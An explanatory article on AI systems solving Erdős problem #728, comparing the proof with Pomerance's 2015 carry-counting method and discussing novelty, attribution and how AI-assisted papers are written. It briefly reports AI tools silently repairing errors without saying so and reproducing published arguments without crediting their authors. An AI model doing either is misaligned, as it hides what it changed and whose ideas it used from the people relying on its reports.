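This limit applies only when b is exactly half of n. Li (2026), in *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400*, allows any a and b for which a! × b! divides n!. For almost all n, the gap can then reach c log n for any constant c below 3/log 12, about 1.207.

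Li's construction uses numbers that are one less than a multiple of a high power of 2 or 3. Such a number ends in a long run of 1s in binary or 2s in base 3, so its digit sum in that base is unusually large, which allows a larger gap. If Li improved only the binary digits, the prime 3 would be the obstacle at 0.91, so Li balances the two bases. The prime 5 would become an obstacle only at 1.24. A forum user, SamKorsky, independently announced the same constant in the days before Li posted the paper.

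Li also lowers the general upper bound on the gap from about 2.9 log n to about 1.44 log n. The old argument bounded the digit sums of a and b separately, while the new one uses the fact that adding two numbers in binary produces at most one carry per place.

### The limit for binomial coefficients

When the k! is present, as in #728, the surplus only has to be at least zero, so the proof needs far fewer carries. The original version required half the expected number of large digits. Requiring carries in only a tiny share of the places lowers the probability of failure to about 2^(−L) in a base where m has L digits.

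With k = exp(c√log M) and a prime near 2k, L is about (√log M)/c. The probability of failure is about exp(−(log 2)(√log M)/c), and there are roughly exp(c√log M) primes to cover. The union bound therefore works if c < (log 2)/c, which means c < √(log 2), or about 0.833. The carry chain matters less for this constant because nearly half of the digits are large in the bases of the largest primes. Pomerance obtains the same constant by counting only large digits.

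The spike margin also has to shrink, since a margin of order √log M would use up too many carries. Sothanaphan sums the bounds p^(1 − t) over the primes instead of multiplying the bound for p = 2 by the number of primes. Because the terms decrease quickly, the sum tends to zero even when t is only log log M.

Sothanaphan gives a heuristic argument that 0.833 is the best possible constant. For larger constants, the same calculation predicts that a typical m has many primes just above k that produce no carries when m is doubled. Such a prime does not divide C(2m, m), so the divisibility fails if the prime divides C(m + k, k), which happens with a fixed positive probability. However, the calculation only predicts an average, and a few values of m might account for nearly all of these primes, leaving most values with none.

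Li (2026) rules this out in *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 Under Dyadic Regularity*, a June 2026 paper on the smallest number that does not divide C(2m, m). For almost all m, this number's logarithm is √(log 2 · log m) plus a much smaller correction, and the proof finds a prime with roughly the same logarithm that does not divide C(2m, m). Li supplied the ideas and strategy, used ChatGPT for much of the technical work and formalized the main results with Aristotle.

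Li does not discuss what the theorem implies for Sothanaphan's constant, but a short argument connects the two. Let p be a missing prime, and let k be the distance from m up to the next multiple of p. Except in the rare cases where p divides m, k is less than p, so p divides m + k but not k!. Therefore p divides C(m + k, k) but not C(2m, m).

For m = 10, for instance, 7 does not divide C(20, 10) = 184,756. The next multiple of 7 after 10 is 14, which is m + k for k = 4, and C(14, 4) = 1,001 = 7 × 143 does not divide 184,756 either. For any c above 0.833, almost all m have a prime below exp(c√log m) that does not divide C(2m, m), so C(m + k, k) does not divide C(2m, m) for at least one k in that range.

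This proves that 0.833 is optimal if every k in the range has to work for almost all m. Problem #728 requires only infinitely many triples, so larger gaps may still be possible for special values of m.

### Three problems or one result?

Bloom's website lists #728, #729 and #401 separately, but the same triples solve all three. According to its entry for #401, the solution is "essentially the same construction" as for #729. The 1975 paper posed #728 and #729 as two parts of one problem, and the website describes #401 as arguably a more precise form of #729.

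Going from #728 to #729 takes some extra work. #728 only requires that no prime has a deficit, while #729 requires a surplus that grows with log m and outweighs the factors in k!. The estimates in the proof of #728 are strong enough to give this surplus, but a person or an AI system had to notice that. Going from #729 to #401 takes very little further work.

The later solutions add more to the evidence about AI if ChatGPT didn't start from the proof of #728. According to the website, the solution of #729 is a modification of the argument for #728, which suggests that the model did start from that proof. But Sothanaphan writes in an appendix that people noticed the connection after AI had solved the problems, so the model may have come up with the method again. That would be more impressive than adapting an existing proof, but it would still be evidence about only one type of problem. When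 estimating how often AI can solve Erdős problems, I would count the three solutions as closer to one success than to three.

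## Whether the solution was new

In mathematics, "new" can refer to the result, the proof or the method. A result is new if nobody has proved it before. A proof is new if nobody has published that argument for that result. A method is new if nobody has used it on similar problems.

In the 2015 article, Pomerance counts carries to prove that m + 1 always divides C(2m, m). That fact is old and has easier proofs, and Pomerance jokes about giving "difficult proofs of easy theorems". But he then uses the same method to prove theorems that appear to be new.

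As far as anyone knows, the solution of #728 was a new result with a new proof. Its method was mostly Pomerance's.

### The literature searches

A literature search with ChatGPT in December 2025, before anyone had announced a proof, found nothing significant on #728. This is weak evidence that the solution was new, partly because the problem's wording on the website was still vague, which made a solution harder to search for.

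The forum user KoishiChan searched again after the proof, once people had agreed on the intended version of the problem, and also found no earlier solution. This later search carries more weight. According to Sothanaphan, KoishiChan had been "highly successful" at finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved. Sothanaphan adds that an earlier solution may still exist, since no search can rule one out.

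Feng and colleagues go further and find it plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions not yet traced to the literature, perhaps as special cases of more general results, but never thought them worth publishing. This is speculation, and #728 is not the best candidate, because anyone who solved the intended version would first have had to notice that the printed question was wrong, and might well have mentioned the error somewhere.

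Both searches were for a solution to the problem, so they provide little evidence about whether the method was new, since a paper can contain the whole method without mentioning Erdős's question. When Tao announced the milestone, he wrote that the result was not in the literature to the best of his knowledge, "although similar results proven by similar methods were located". The closest of them is in Pomerance's article.

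### Pomerance's 2015 theorem

The number m + 1 always divides C(2m, m). Pomerance, of Dartmouth College, began by asking whether there is another number k for which m + k always does, a question he calls naive.

Pomerance shows that for every k other than 1, m + k fails to divide C(2m, m) for infinitely many m. For k = 2, the division fails whenever m + 2 is a power of 2. When m is 6, for example, 8 does not divide C(12, 6) = 924. But by Theorem 2 of his article, for each fixed positive k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m.

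For each prime p, the proof compares the number of factors of p in m + k with the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. If p is at least 2k, there are always enough carries, for the same reason as in the AI proof.

For each smaller prime p, Pomerance compares the two quantities with a threshold of D/(5 log D), where D is the number of base-p digits that numbers up to x can have. If doubling m in base p produces more carries than this threshold, and m + k contains no more factors of p than the threshold, then the power of p dividing m + k also divides the binomial coefficient C(2m, m).

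Few values of m are exceptions. Pomerance bounds the number with too few carries by counting digit patterns. When m produces few carries, nearly all its digits come from the smaller half of the range, which is true of only a tiny share of patterns. Values of m for which m + k contains too many factors of p are also rare, because high powers of p have few multiples. There are only finitely many primes below 2k, so the exceptions for all of them together still make up a vanishing share of the values of m.

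For numbers with 1,000 binary digits, the line is at about 29. Doubling such a number typically produces about 500 carries, and only one number in 1,024 has ten or more factors of 2, so the line could be almost anywhere between 10 and 500.

### How close the AI proof is

The table compares this proof with the AI proof of #728.

| Step | Pomerance, 2015 | AI proof |
|---|---|---|
| Number that must divide C(2m, m) | m + k | C(m + k, k) |
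| Size of k | fixed | about a constant times log m |
| Large primes | the last digits of m all carry | same argument |
| Carries required for a small prime | more than D/(5 log D) | half the expected number of large digits |
| Allowance for factors of a small prime | up to D/(5 log D) | slightly more than the block must contain |
| Bound on numbers with few carries | direct count of digit patterns | Chernoff bound |
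| Combining the small primes | add up the exceptions | same argument |
| Conclusion | true for almost all m | true for some m between M and 2M |

The two arguments are even closer than this suggests, because the core of the AI proof is Pomerance's theorem for k divisors at once. The proof relies on finding an m such that, for every prime p, no number from m + 1 to m + k contains more factors of p than there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. By Kummer's theorem, this is equivalent to every number from m + 1 to m + k dividing C(2m, m). For instance, when m is 5 and k is 2, both 6 and 7 divide C(10, 5) = 252.

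Getting from there to #728 requires letting k grow with m. Pomerance states the theorem only for fixed k, but the estimates in its proof show how the number of exceptions depends on k. If one adds them up for all the numbers from m + 1 to m + k, the number of exceptions up to x is at most

6k² × x^(1 − 1/(5 log 2k)) + 2k² × x^(1 − 1/(5 + 5 log log x)).

The 2015 estimates were already strong enough for #728. With k = C log x, both terms tend to zero as a share of x as x grows, however large C is. When k is log x and x has 260 digits, the exceptions make up less than a fifth of the numbers up to x. The AI proof's estimates work only when x has at least about 1,400 digits.

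The remaining step is to show that if each number in the block divides C(2m, m), then so does C(m + k, k). For this, the AI proof uses its bound on what is left after dividing by k!, which is equivalent to saying that C(m + k, k) always divides the least common multiple of m + 1, …, m + k. For example, the least common multiple of 6, 7 and 8 is 168, which is 3 × C(8, 3). If every number in the block divides C(2m, m), then so does their least common multiple, and therefore so does C(m + k, k).

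That bound is the only essential part of the proof missing from the 2015 article. Pomerance considers a whole block there as the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k), without dividing by k!. He remarks that it is "not difficult" to amend the proof so that this product divides C(2m, m) for almost all m, and that k can even grow, if slowly. But Erdős's old upper bound still applies to this product, so further work on that version could not have settled #728 for large C.

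Other parts of the argument are even older. The triples in the AI proof have the same form as the examples in the 1975 paper. According to Sothanaphan, the published solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem already cover blocks that grow like log n, though only for a small multiple of log n and for the product without k!. Sothanaphan lists two differences between the AI proof and Pomerance's theorem, the growing block and the divisor C(m + k, k). Those solutions make the first difference less significant.

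The new contribution was to combine a known way of counting carries with an elementary fact about binomial coefficients, and to apply both to a question that people had mostly ignored. The combination is easy to follow once written down, though that doesn't mean it was easy to find. However, there is no record of experts trying and failing to find it.

Some experts were working on harder, related questions. In 2025, Bloom and Ernie Croot proved that there are infinitely many numbers whose digits are nearly all small in several large bases at once, a weak version of the result sought in Graham's $1,000 problem. Doubling such a number produces unusually few carries, whereas #728 requires many, which is the usual case. Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin had also settled a question Pomerance left open in 2015 by showing that m divides C(2m, m) for slightly more than one m in eleven. These mathematicians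 had the techniques for #728 but probably lacked a reason to look at it.

### Pomerance's own solution

While Sothanaphan was writing up the proof, people on the forum asked Pomerance about it. According to Sothanaphan, Pomerance replied on 11 January 2026, five days after the final Lean proof, that modifying the 2015 argument should give a similar result. The modification used a lemma identical to the AI proof's bound for dividing by k!.

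Pomerance then wrote a short note. One version is dated 27 January, and a later one is in the format of the journal *Integers*. Pomerance proves that for almost all m, C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√log m), which is more than enough to settle #728. Pomerance refers only to "a problem of Erdős" and recent work on it using AI, and suggests comparing the two proofs.

Pomerance's proof is little more than a page long and closely follows the 2015 argument. He raises the cutoff from D/(5 log D) to D/log D, estimates the number of digit patterns more carefully, and adds the lemma.

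This is strong evidence that the method was already available, but weaker evidence about how hard the problem was before January. By the time Pomerance replied, the forum had settled what the question was, and the AI proof had shown that the answer was yes and that C(m + k, k) was the right divisor. Sothanaphan doesn't say whether Pomerance came up with the lemma independently or took it from the AI proof. Without these hints, an expert might have needed an afternoon or much longer.

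Pomerance wrote the note after the AI proof, so it does not affect who was first. But it shows that the AI had not found a kind of argument that human mathematicians had missed.

### Did the model copy Pomerance?

Barreto takes a modest view of the result. He worked on the Google DeepMind study, which includes his assessment of four solutions he had helped to produce, to problems #205, #401, #728 and #729. Feng and colleagues report that he "stresses that the arguments closely follow prior human arguments", and they describe the solutions to #401, #728 and #729 as apparently inspired by Pomerance. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, but Barreto had little to gain from playing down his own results.

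The resemblance between the two proofs is consistent with several things "inspired" could mean. GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned the method from Pomerance's article or from later papers that built on it, or it may have put the argument together from textbook facts about carries and random digits.

One worry is that a language model may reproduce an idea from its training data without crediting the source, and without any sign in its output that there was one. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". A mathematician who knowingly adapted Pomerance's proof would cite it, but if a model adapts it, the person who posts the result may not know there is anything to cite, and may in good faith present the idea as the model's own.

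Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it can't show whether the proof was borrowed. Feng and colleagues could look through the reasoning logs of their own system, Aletheia, to see whether it had opened the relevant paper, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out influence from training.

Aletheia's solution of #1089 matched a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Its logs contain no record of it opening that paper, but they contain many references to the sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

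In the other case, Aletheia answered part of #935 with the same construction that Wouter van Doorn had posted on 20 November 2025 on the page for a different problem. Copying is much less likely here, because the logs contain no visit to that page and the comment was too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. The construction also relies on standard facts about an equation well known to number theorists, so two solvers could easily have found it independently.

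Problem #728 could be like either. Neither Sothanaphan nor Feng and colleagues report checking GPT-5.2 Pro's reasoning for signs of Pomerance's article. The article is a plausible source because it had been available for more than ten years, but Kummer's theorem is the obvious place to start on a question about central binomial coefficients.

One argument for crediting the AI systems is that, whatever they borrowed, nobody had explicitly addressed this problem before. Pomerance's article doesn't mention #728, and its theorem doesn't imply the answer because it is about fixed k. Mathematicians routinely prove new theorems with old methods, and they credit both the person who proved the theorem and the person who invented the method. By that standard, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle deserve credit for the result and Pomerance for much of the approach. Tao took a similar view in his March 2026 correction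 to his announcement.

The reply is right about the result but overstates the achievement. One reason nobody had addressed the problem is that its printed version was trivial, and the intended version became clear only shortly before AI solved it. The problem had been on record for 50 years, but this doesn't show that people had spent that long trying to solve it.

### The same test on four other problems

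People announced AI solutions to several other Erdős problems around the same time, and most of those solutions were less new than the one to #728 in at least one respect.

| Problem | Was the result new? | Was the proof new? | Was the method new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #728 | yes, as far as anyone knows | yes | mostly not |
| #205 | yes, as far as anyone knows | yes | similar in spirit to an earlier comment |
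| #281 | no, two older theorems imply it | yes | different from the older route |
| #397 | no, a 2012 contest problem is nearly identical | probably not | no |
| #333 | no, a 1977 theorem implies it | no, for Aletheia's answer | no |

**Problem #397** is also about central binomial coefficients. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make one product of them equal another, with no coefficient used twice. In January 2026, Neel Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, which found infinitely many. For any k from 3 upwards, the central binomial coefficients C(2m, m) for

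m = k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2

have the same product as those for

m = k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1.

When k is 3, the two sets are 3, 4, 50 and 2, 6, 49. Each central binomial coefficient C(2m, m) is 2(2m − 1)/m times the one before it, so going from 49 to 50 multiplies the coefficient by 198/50, or 3.96. The other two coefficients in each set multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 and 6 × 924 = 5,544. Since 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, the products for the two full sets are equal. The general case works the same way, because the last number in the first set was chosen to make the products equal.

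Erdős Problem #397 turned out to be nearly identical to a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One poster in an online discussion of the test had called the question "too easy". Harvey (2026), by contrast, introduced Erdős's problems in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* as ones that had "stumped mathematicians for decades".

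The result on #397 was not new. Aletheia had already found the same counterexample in December 2025, but Feng and colleagues were still checking the literature and had not announced it. The two systems came from different companies but produced the same formulas, including terms as specific as 8k² − 8k + 2. Both may have learned the formulas from discussions of the contest problem, or these may be the natural ones to try.

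**Problem #281** is the most interesting comparison because it is almost the reverse of #728. It starts with an infinite list of whole numbers and a chosen remainder for each. An integer is crossed out if dividing it by at least one number in the list leaves the remainder chosen for that number. Erdős and Graham considered lists for which almost no integers survive, whichever remainders are chosen. They asked whether a finite part of such a list is enough to bring the share of survivors below any given level, with the same finite part working for every choice of remainders.

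Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to obtain a proof that the answer is yes, again in January 2026. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder.

Shortly afterwards, KoishiChan noticed that two older theorems gave the answer almost immediately. The mathematician C. A. Rogers proved that, for a finite list, the most integers survive when every chosen remainder is 0, which means crossing out exactly the multiples of the numbers in the list. The second theorem, from Davenport and Erdős's *On sequences of positive integers* (1936), implies that if almost no integers survive when the multiples of every number in the whole list are crossed out, then the share surviving longer and longer finite parts of the list tends to zero. By Rogers's theorem, any other choice of remainders leaves no larger a share, which answers the question.

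Erdős had helped prove one of these theorems more than 40 years before posing the problem, but apparently didn't connect the two. Rogers never published the other, which appeared in a 1966 textbook as a private communication. Even specialists in the area didn't know about it.

The result of #281 was already implicit in the literature, whereas nobody has found published theorems that imply #728. But GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 was more original than its proof of #728. Tao described it as "rather different" from the earlier route, and Feng and colleagues also note that the two solutions are distinct. #281 is therefore arguably better evidence of what the models could do without a close human template.

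Problem #333, the subject of Barreto's false alarm at Christmas, is the clearest failure. It concerns a set A that contains almost none of the whole numbers. The question is whether there is always a set B so sparse that the number of its members up to N becomes negligible compared with √N, yet every member of A is a sum of two members of B.

In 1977 Erdős and Donald Newman proved that most sets of a given size have no such B. For most sets of about N^0.6 numbers up to N, B must have at least about √N/2 members. Such sets, for a rapidly growing sequence of values of N, can be combined into a single A that is still sparse, so the answer to #333 is no. Erdős and Newman didn't spell out this last step in their paper, but called it a familiar process.

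The user KoishiChan pointed this out within hours, and Feng and colleagues describe the correction as their team's. Aletheia had found the 1977 paper weeks earlier. Its answer gave Erdős and Newman's argument without naming them, then cited their paper in the last line. Without that citation, readers could easily have mistaken the answer for an original proof.

Problem #205, about writing numbers as a power of 2 plus a number with few prime factors, is the closest to #728. Barreto was partly responsible for this solution too, and Feng and colleagues list it as a novel autonomous result. But they say GPT-5.2 Pro's argument resembles a heuristic argument (a reason to expect an answer, short of a proof) that van Doorn had posted in the problem's discussion thread. Turning a heuristic into a proof can be hard, and the proof counts as new even if its idea was not.

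A case from later in the spring of 2026 depends more clearly on a new technique than any of these. Price used a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a single prompt. Scientific American reported that some prominent mathematicians had tried the problem without success, and that the model seemed to have used "a totally new method for problems of this kind". Problem #728 had no history of failed attempts, and its proof did not use a new method.

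## Turning the Lean proof into a readable paper

By 6 January 2026, problem #728 had a complete proof that few people could read comfortably. A Lean file contains every step but gives little indication of which steps contain the main idea and which are routine. Anyone who wanted to judge the argument's originality needed a version in ordinary prose.

### Sothanaphan's translation

Nat Sothanaphan wrote the prose version with ChatGPT's help. He explains in an appendix that he did so because the solution was a milestone and people would want to know how complex and new the proof was. The Lean form made the proof easier to trust but "may not be readily digestible".

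He discloses that ChatGPT wrote "a large fraction of the words" and links to the conversation. It contains many drafts but not the finished paper, because he later rewrote significant parts himself. He also checked everything by hand, to about the standard he would want before submitting his own paper to a journal, but warns that mistakes are still possible.

The check mattered because Lean had verified Alexeev's file, not the English proof. If a translator drops a condition or misreads a definition, the English proof might be invalid even though the theorem is true.

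The translation also involved some judgement, because Aristotle divides a proof into pieces that it can prove, which aren't always the pieces that help a reader. For instance, the paper's Lemma 11, about numbers with too few carries, corresponds to three Lean lemmas, one that bounds the bad cases and two that add them up over the primes.

### How the paper grew

Sothanaphan started by extracting a readable proof and added the relevant literature in later rounds. The reference list gives 10 January as the day he consulted Alexeev's file and Bloom's page on #728. Pomerance replied to the forum on 11 January, and AI solved problem #401 the same day, so he must have added the passages about both later, along with the appendix that connects #728 to #729 and #401 through a more general theorem.

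The paper began as a translation of one Lean file, and these additions gave it stronger results and a fuller account of Pomerance's earlier work. But Alexeev's file proves only #728, so it doesn't verify the added material, some of which ChatGPT drafted. Readers have to rely on Sothanaphan's checking of that material or check it themselves.

Sothanaphan words the central claim carefully. In the abstract, he calls #728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as" fully resolved autonomously by an AI system, and in the appendix he calls it the first "recognized" one. Both phrases describe a consensus on the forum, which he could document. To call it simply the first, he would have had to rule out earlier AI solutions that nobody had noticed. He also writes that nobody had found an earlier human solution "as of the date of this writing". He ends the abstract by comparing the proof's overall strategy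 to earlier work by Erdős and Pomerance.

The claim of autonomy applies to the proof, not the paper. A person decided to produce the paper, chose its contents and rewrote the model's drafts.

### Rewriting a proof on demand

Tao announced the milestone in a five-part thread on Mastodon, a social network, but wanted to talk mainly about the new ability to quickly write and rewrite explanations of a proof, which he found "more interesting than the solution itself".

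Writing a readable paper normally takes so long that authors seldom write a second version. When a referee asks for changes, they may fix the proof of a single lemma, but they often avoid reorganizing the whole paper because it is a lot of work and could easily introduce new errors. Tao thinks AI reduces both the work and the risk of errors. A language model can do much of the rewriting, a proof assistant can verify the resulting argument, and the person in charge doesn't have to be the one who found the proof.

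Problem #728 was a good demonstration because the proof quickly went through several forms, and almost every step started from someone else's text.

| Form of the proof | Who produced it | Starting point | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal argument | GPT-5.2 Pro, prompted by Barreto | its own first attempt and the repaired question | Aristotle, while formalizing it |
| Lean proof of 6 January | Aristotle, run by Barreto | the informal argument | Lean |
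| Simplified Lean proof | Aristotle, run by Alexeev | the earlier Lean proof | Lean |
| Prose drafts | ChatGPT, with Sothanaphan | the simplified Lean proof | Sothanaphan |
| Finished paper | Sothanaphan, with much of ChatGPT's text | the drafts | Sothanaphan, by hand |

Tao imagines people making their own versions at whatever level of rigor and precision they want. For #728, readers may need very different amounts of detail. A specialist who knows Kummer's theorem needs little more than a page, as Pomerance's note shows. A student might first want to see the digits worked out for one prime. A reader suspicious of the phrase "sufficiently large" could ask for that part in full detail and the rest in outline.

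Tao still wanted one official paper, written to the highest standard, and he preferred people to write its most essential parts. Routine proofs could be left to some combination of AI-generated text and Lean code. The looser AI-written versions would supplement this paper.

However, Lean checks only formal proofs, so it can catch errors in a rewritten explanation only if somebody formalizes the new text. Even then, a successful formalization doesn't prove that the text was right, because Aristotle may repair a mistake without reporting it, as it did with ChatGPT's faulty map in the paper on matching integers to multiples. Someone has to compare the text with the formal proof and report the differences.

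Alexeev formalized Pomerance's note on the problem, and Pomerance received the corrections that resulted. Using formalization to correct prose that a person has written may be more dependable than generating new text from a Lean file. The note is also short enough for Pomerance to compare every correction with what he meant.

### Who should write the paper

A few weeks after the proof, Feng, Barreto and their coauthors took a stricter position than Tao. They hold that humans should always write mathematics papers, even when the AI-generated content is entirely correct. An author has to answer for the mathematics and for the honesty of the exposition, including whether it credits the right sources, and they argue that only humans can do that.

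They followed this rule for their own results, rewriting the answers of their system Aletheia before publishing them. They corrected small inaccuracies, added remarks where the original was wrong and cut prose that was far wordier than a journal would accept. But they tried to preserve the original style and format, left the core logic alone and promised to post the raw outputs. In practice Sothanaphan did something fairly similar, and the main difference is how many of the model's sentences were kept.

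The argument from responsibility also doesn't fully support their conclusion. It shows that a person must take responsibility for a paper, but people often take responsibility for sentences they didn't write, as co-authors do when they sign a joint paper. Sothanaphan checked every step and put his name to the result, so he is responsible for it.

The better argument for writing the paper oneself is attribution, and in the case of #728 the missing credit was Pomerance's. Someone who rebuilds an argument in their own words is more likely to ask who thought of it first than someone who corrects a fluent draft. This is only a tendency, since whether someone searches the literature also depends on how careful they are.

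According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the mathematician Martin Hairer has proposed a routine for handling AI output. He checks it adversarially, traces its sources, rewrites it in his own words, and discloses the use of AI when it materially affects the mathematics.

In June 2026 the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, addressed many of the same concerns. It came out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands and contains 23 recommendations. According to these, mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, make their work easier to review (with formal proofs where feasible) and actively look for the sources of AI-generated ideas. If they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.

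Sothanaphan's paper, written five months earlier, already does most of this. It fits less well with the recommendation to credit humans, not automated systems, because it credits the proof to GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. If Barreto's account is right, naming a person as the source of the ideas would be false. The declaration's reason for the recommendation is that AI can obscure the human work behind a result but doesn't replace it. This describes Pomerance's part in #728 well, but it doesn't settle how a paper's abstract should credit a proof whose immediate source is a machine.

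### What a correct proof can leave out

Ten months after the proof, the applied mathematician Charles-Albert Lehalle argued in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) that even if a computer can certify a theorem, a paper also conveys why its authors chose the problem, how they approached it, and how the reasoning fits together. He recalls that when he submitted a joint paper published in 2018, much of the discussion was about whether to split it in two, and none was about whether the proofs were correct.

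On this view, a good paper makes clear which steps are weak links, meaning they keep the result from being stronger, so that others know where to work. It also makes clear which steps are strong links that others can reuse elsewhere. In the proof of #728, the union bound is a weak link because it limits how large the gap can be. The lemma on how k! cancels most of the small prime factors is a strong link, and Pomerance used the same lemma in his own proof.

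Lehalle complains that Lean scripts convey no purpose and mix the main line of reasoning with its supporting details so that nobody can tell them apart. He allows that software might one day help people extract the reasoning. ChatGPT and Sothanaphan had already done much of this for #728 in January. This case was favourable because the argument was short and specialists knew the method. It gives no reason to think the 1.2-million-line Lean proof for the unit distance problem would be as easy to translate.

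In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) finds AI models' spelling, grammar and formatting close to flawless. But he says they often dwell on trivial points and rush through, or even obscure, the most interesting part of an argument. They also tend to leave out the overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue. ChatGPT's raw proof of problem #1196, the 60-year-old question that Price solved with one prompt, had similar problems. Scientific American quotes a description of the proof as "actually quite poor", so an expert had to work out what it meant.

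AI-written mathematical exposition is likely to improve, and some evidence suggests it already has. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, experts graded four systems on exposition as well as correctness. The systems used models publicly available in late May 2026. According to Tao, seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

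Tao's more unusual worry is that the writing could become too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these to see where to slow down. As an example, Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in Tao's own frustrated annotations. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out. In an AI-polished proof, the hard steps may look as easy as the routine ones, which makes the proof pleasant to read but difficult to learn from.

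Sothanaphan's paper has a version of this problem that better prose wouldn't solve. He can describe how the forum, Barreto and the two systems arrived at the proof, but a finished Lean file contains no record of what was hard to find. *From Solvers to Research* reports a related point from Timothy Gowers, that human proofs commonly omit the moves that led to the discovery. Readers can at least ask a human author about those moves, but the developers of a commercial model keep much of its workings secret, and Tao describes current AI tools as quite opaque about how they solve problems.

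### More proofs than readers

Problem #728 received a great deal of attention for a minor theorem. Later AI solutions could not count on the same treatment.

Later in 2026, Tao wrote in another thread that mathematics was moving from proof scarcity to proof abundance. The wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems had nearly twenty full or partial solutions awaiting assessment. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the solution of #1196 became widely known, only one or two had been waiting at a time. By August, Tao was writing of dozens of AI-generated submissions on Bloom's site. No expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

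Formal verification helps with only part of this, because somebody would still have to explain the verified results and referees would still have to decide which deserved publication. Lehalle reports that several journals have already stopped considering new manuscripts because automated submissions overwhelmed them.

Tao would like mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for the work that follows. He most values the slowest part, in which a field restates the result in its natural generality, replaces the first proof with the right one and connects the result to related results. Sothanaphan's general theorem and Pomerance's page-long argument are small examples, and both received far less publicity than the original proof.

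He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with correct attributions. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The rule doesn't require the authors to have found the proof or typed every sentence, so someone who had checked a proof as closely as Sothanaphan did could meet it. Under this rule, Price could not publish his results alone, even if they passed in Lean, and would need a collaborator who understood the proofs.

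## Why Terence Tao called it a milestone

On 7 January 2026, the day after Aristotle produced the final proof, Tao wrote that the use of AI tools on Erdős problems had "passed a milestone". Most of his thread was about rewriting proofs. He explained why he saw a milestone in one long sentence and qualified nearly every part of it.

### One sentence and its qualifiers

Tao limited his claim to progress on one collection of problems rather than mathematics or AI in general. His post doesn't name a model or a company.

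Tao says that AI solved #728 "more or less autonomously", after "some feedback from an initial attempt". He presumably wrote "more or less" because the AI didn't produce the finished theorem from Erdős's question alone. He doesn't say what the feedback contained, so readers can't tell from his post alone whether someone supplied a mathematical idea. According to Sothanaphan, nobody did, and the feedback was about which question to answer.

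Tao also says that the solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. He is judging success by a forum's consensus, not claiming that AI answered the question Erdős printed, which has the trivial solution a = n. Even so, the remark is praise, because AI systems often prove something correct that nobody wanted to know. According to Feng and colleagues, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers that Google DeepMind's Aletheia gave in December 2025 rested on a reading that missed Erdős's intent.

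Tao also qualified the claim that the result was new, writing that it was not in the literature "to the best of our knowledge". "Our" presumably means the people on the forum, who had not had long to look because the proof was only a day old. He noted in the same post that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. This happened again in January with #281 and #397. But Feng and colleagues still listed #728 as a novel autonomous result in the 5 February version of their paper.

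Tao concedes that people had found similar results with similar methods. He describes the solution as largely consistent with other recent cases in which AI used existing methods on Erdős problems, so he is not crediting the AI systems with a new technique.

Tao called this proof a milestone despite his qualifiers, each of which matches a way in which an earlier claim had failed. Aristotle's proof of #124 settled an easier version of the question, its result on #1026 was already in print, and two mathematicians did part of the work on the solution of #848. Problem #728 was apparently the first case Tao knew of with none of these defects.

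### Why nobody had solved it before

Tao attributes #728's 50 years without a solution to its faulty wording, which hid the real question until a few months before the proof, and not to difficulty, as people tend to assume with a problem that old.

This explanation supports the claim that the result was new, because it gives a reason why the literature would not already contain it. The same reason also makes the result less impressive.

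Tao calls the case unusual in this respect, but something similar happened with problem #75. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to the problem as it appeared on Bloom's website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues then learned from outside experts that Erdős's own formulation was flawed, and they did not count the solution as a success. The formulation of #728 was also flawed, but people noticed while Barreto was still working on the problem, so he could ask GPT-5.2 Pro to try again.

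### Caveats and a correction

Within days, Tao posted an addendum because people had quoted parts of the thread out of context. He didn't say which parts, but he directed readers to his wiki's caveats about drawing broader conclusions from AI's progress on Erdős problems.

The Decoder summarizes several of these caveats. Some Erdős problems are vastly harder than others, and an easy one may have stayed open for decades only because hardly anyone had worked on it. Literature reviews are often incomplete. People also rarely report failures, so a list of successes doesn't show the success rate.

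The warning about literature was already in the thread. The other warnings concern how much #728 can show about AI's chances on the next problem, which commenters there had hardly discussed. Someone could quote Tao's sentence with all its qualifiers and still wrongly conclude that AI was about to work through the whole list of Erdős problems.

Tao addressed this more directly on 14 January, in the post that set out his four-part scale from fully autonomous solutions to mostly human papers. By then, he had enough examples to see "an empirical tradeoff" between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel it was. He noted that in many but not all cases at the autonomous end of the scale, people had found a very similar result with a similar method, which describes #728 well.

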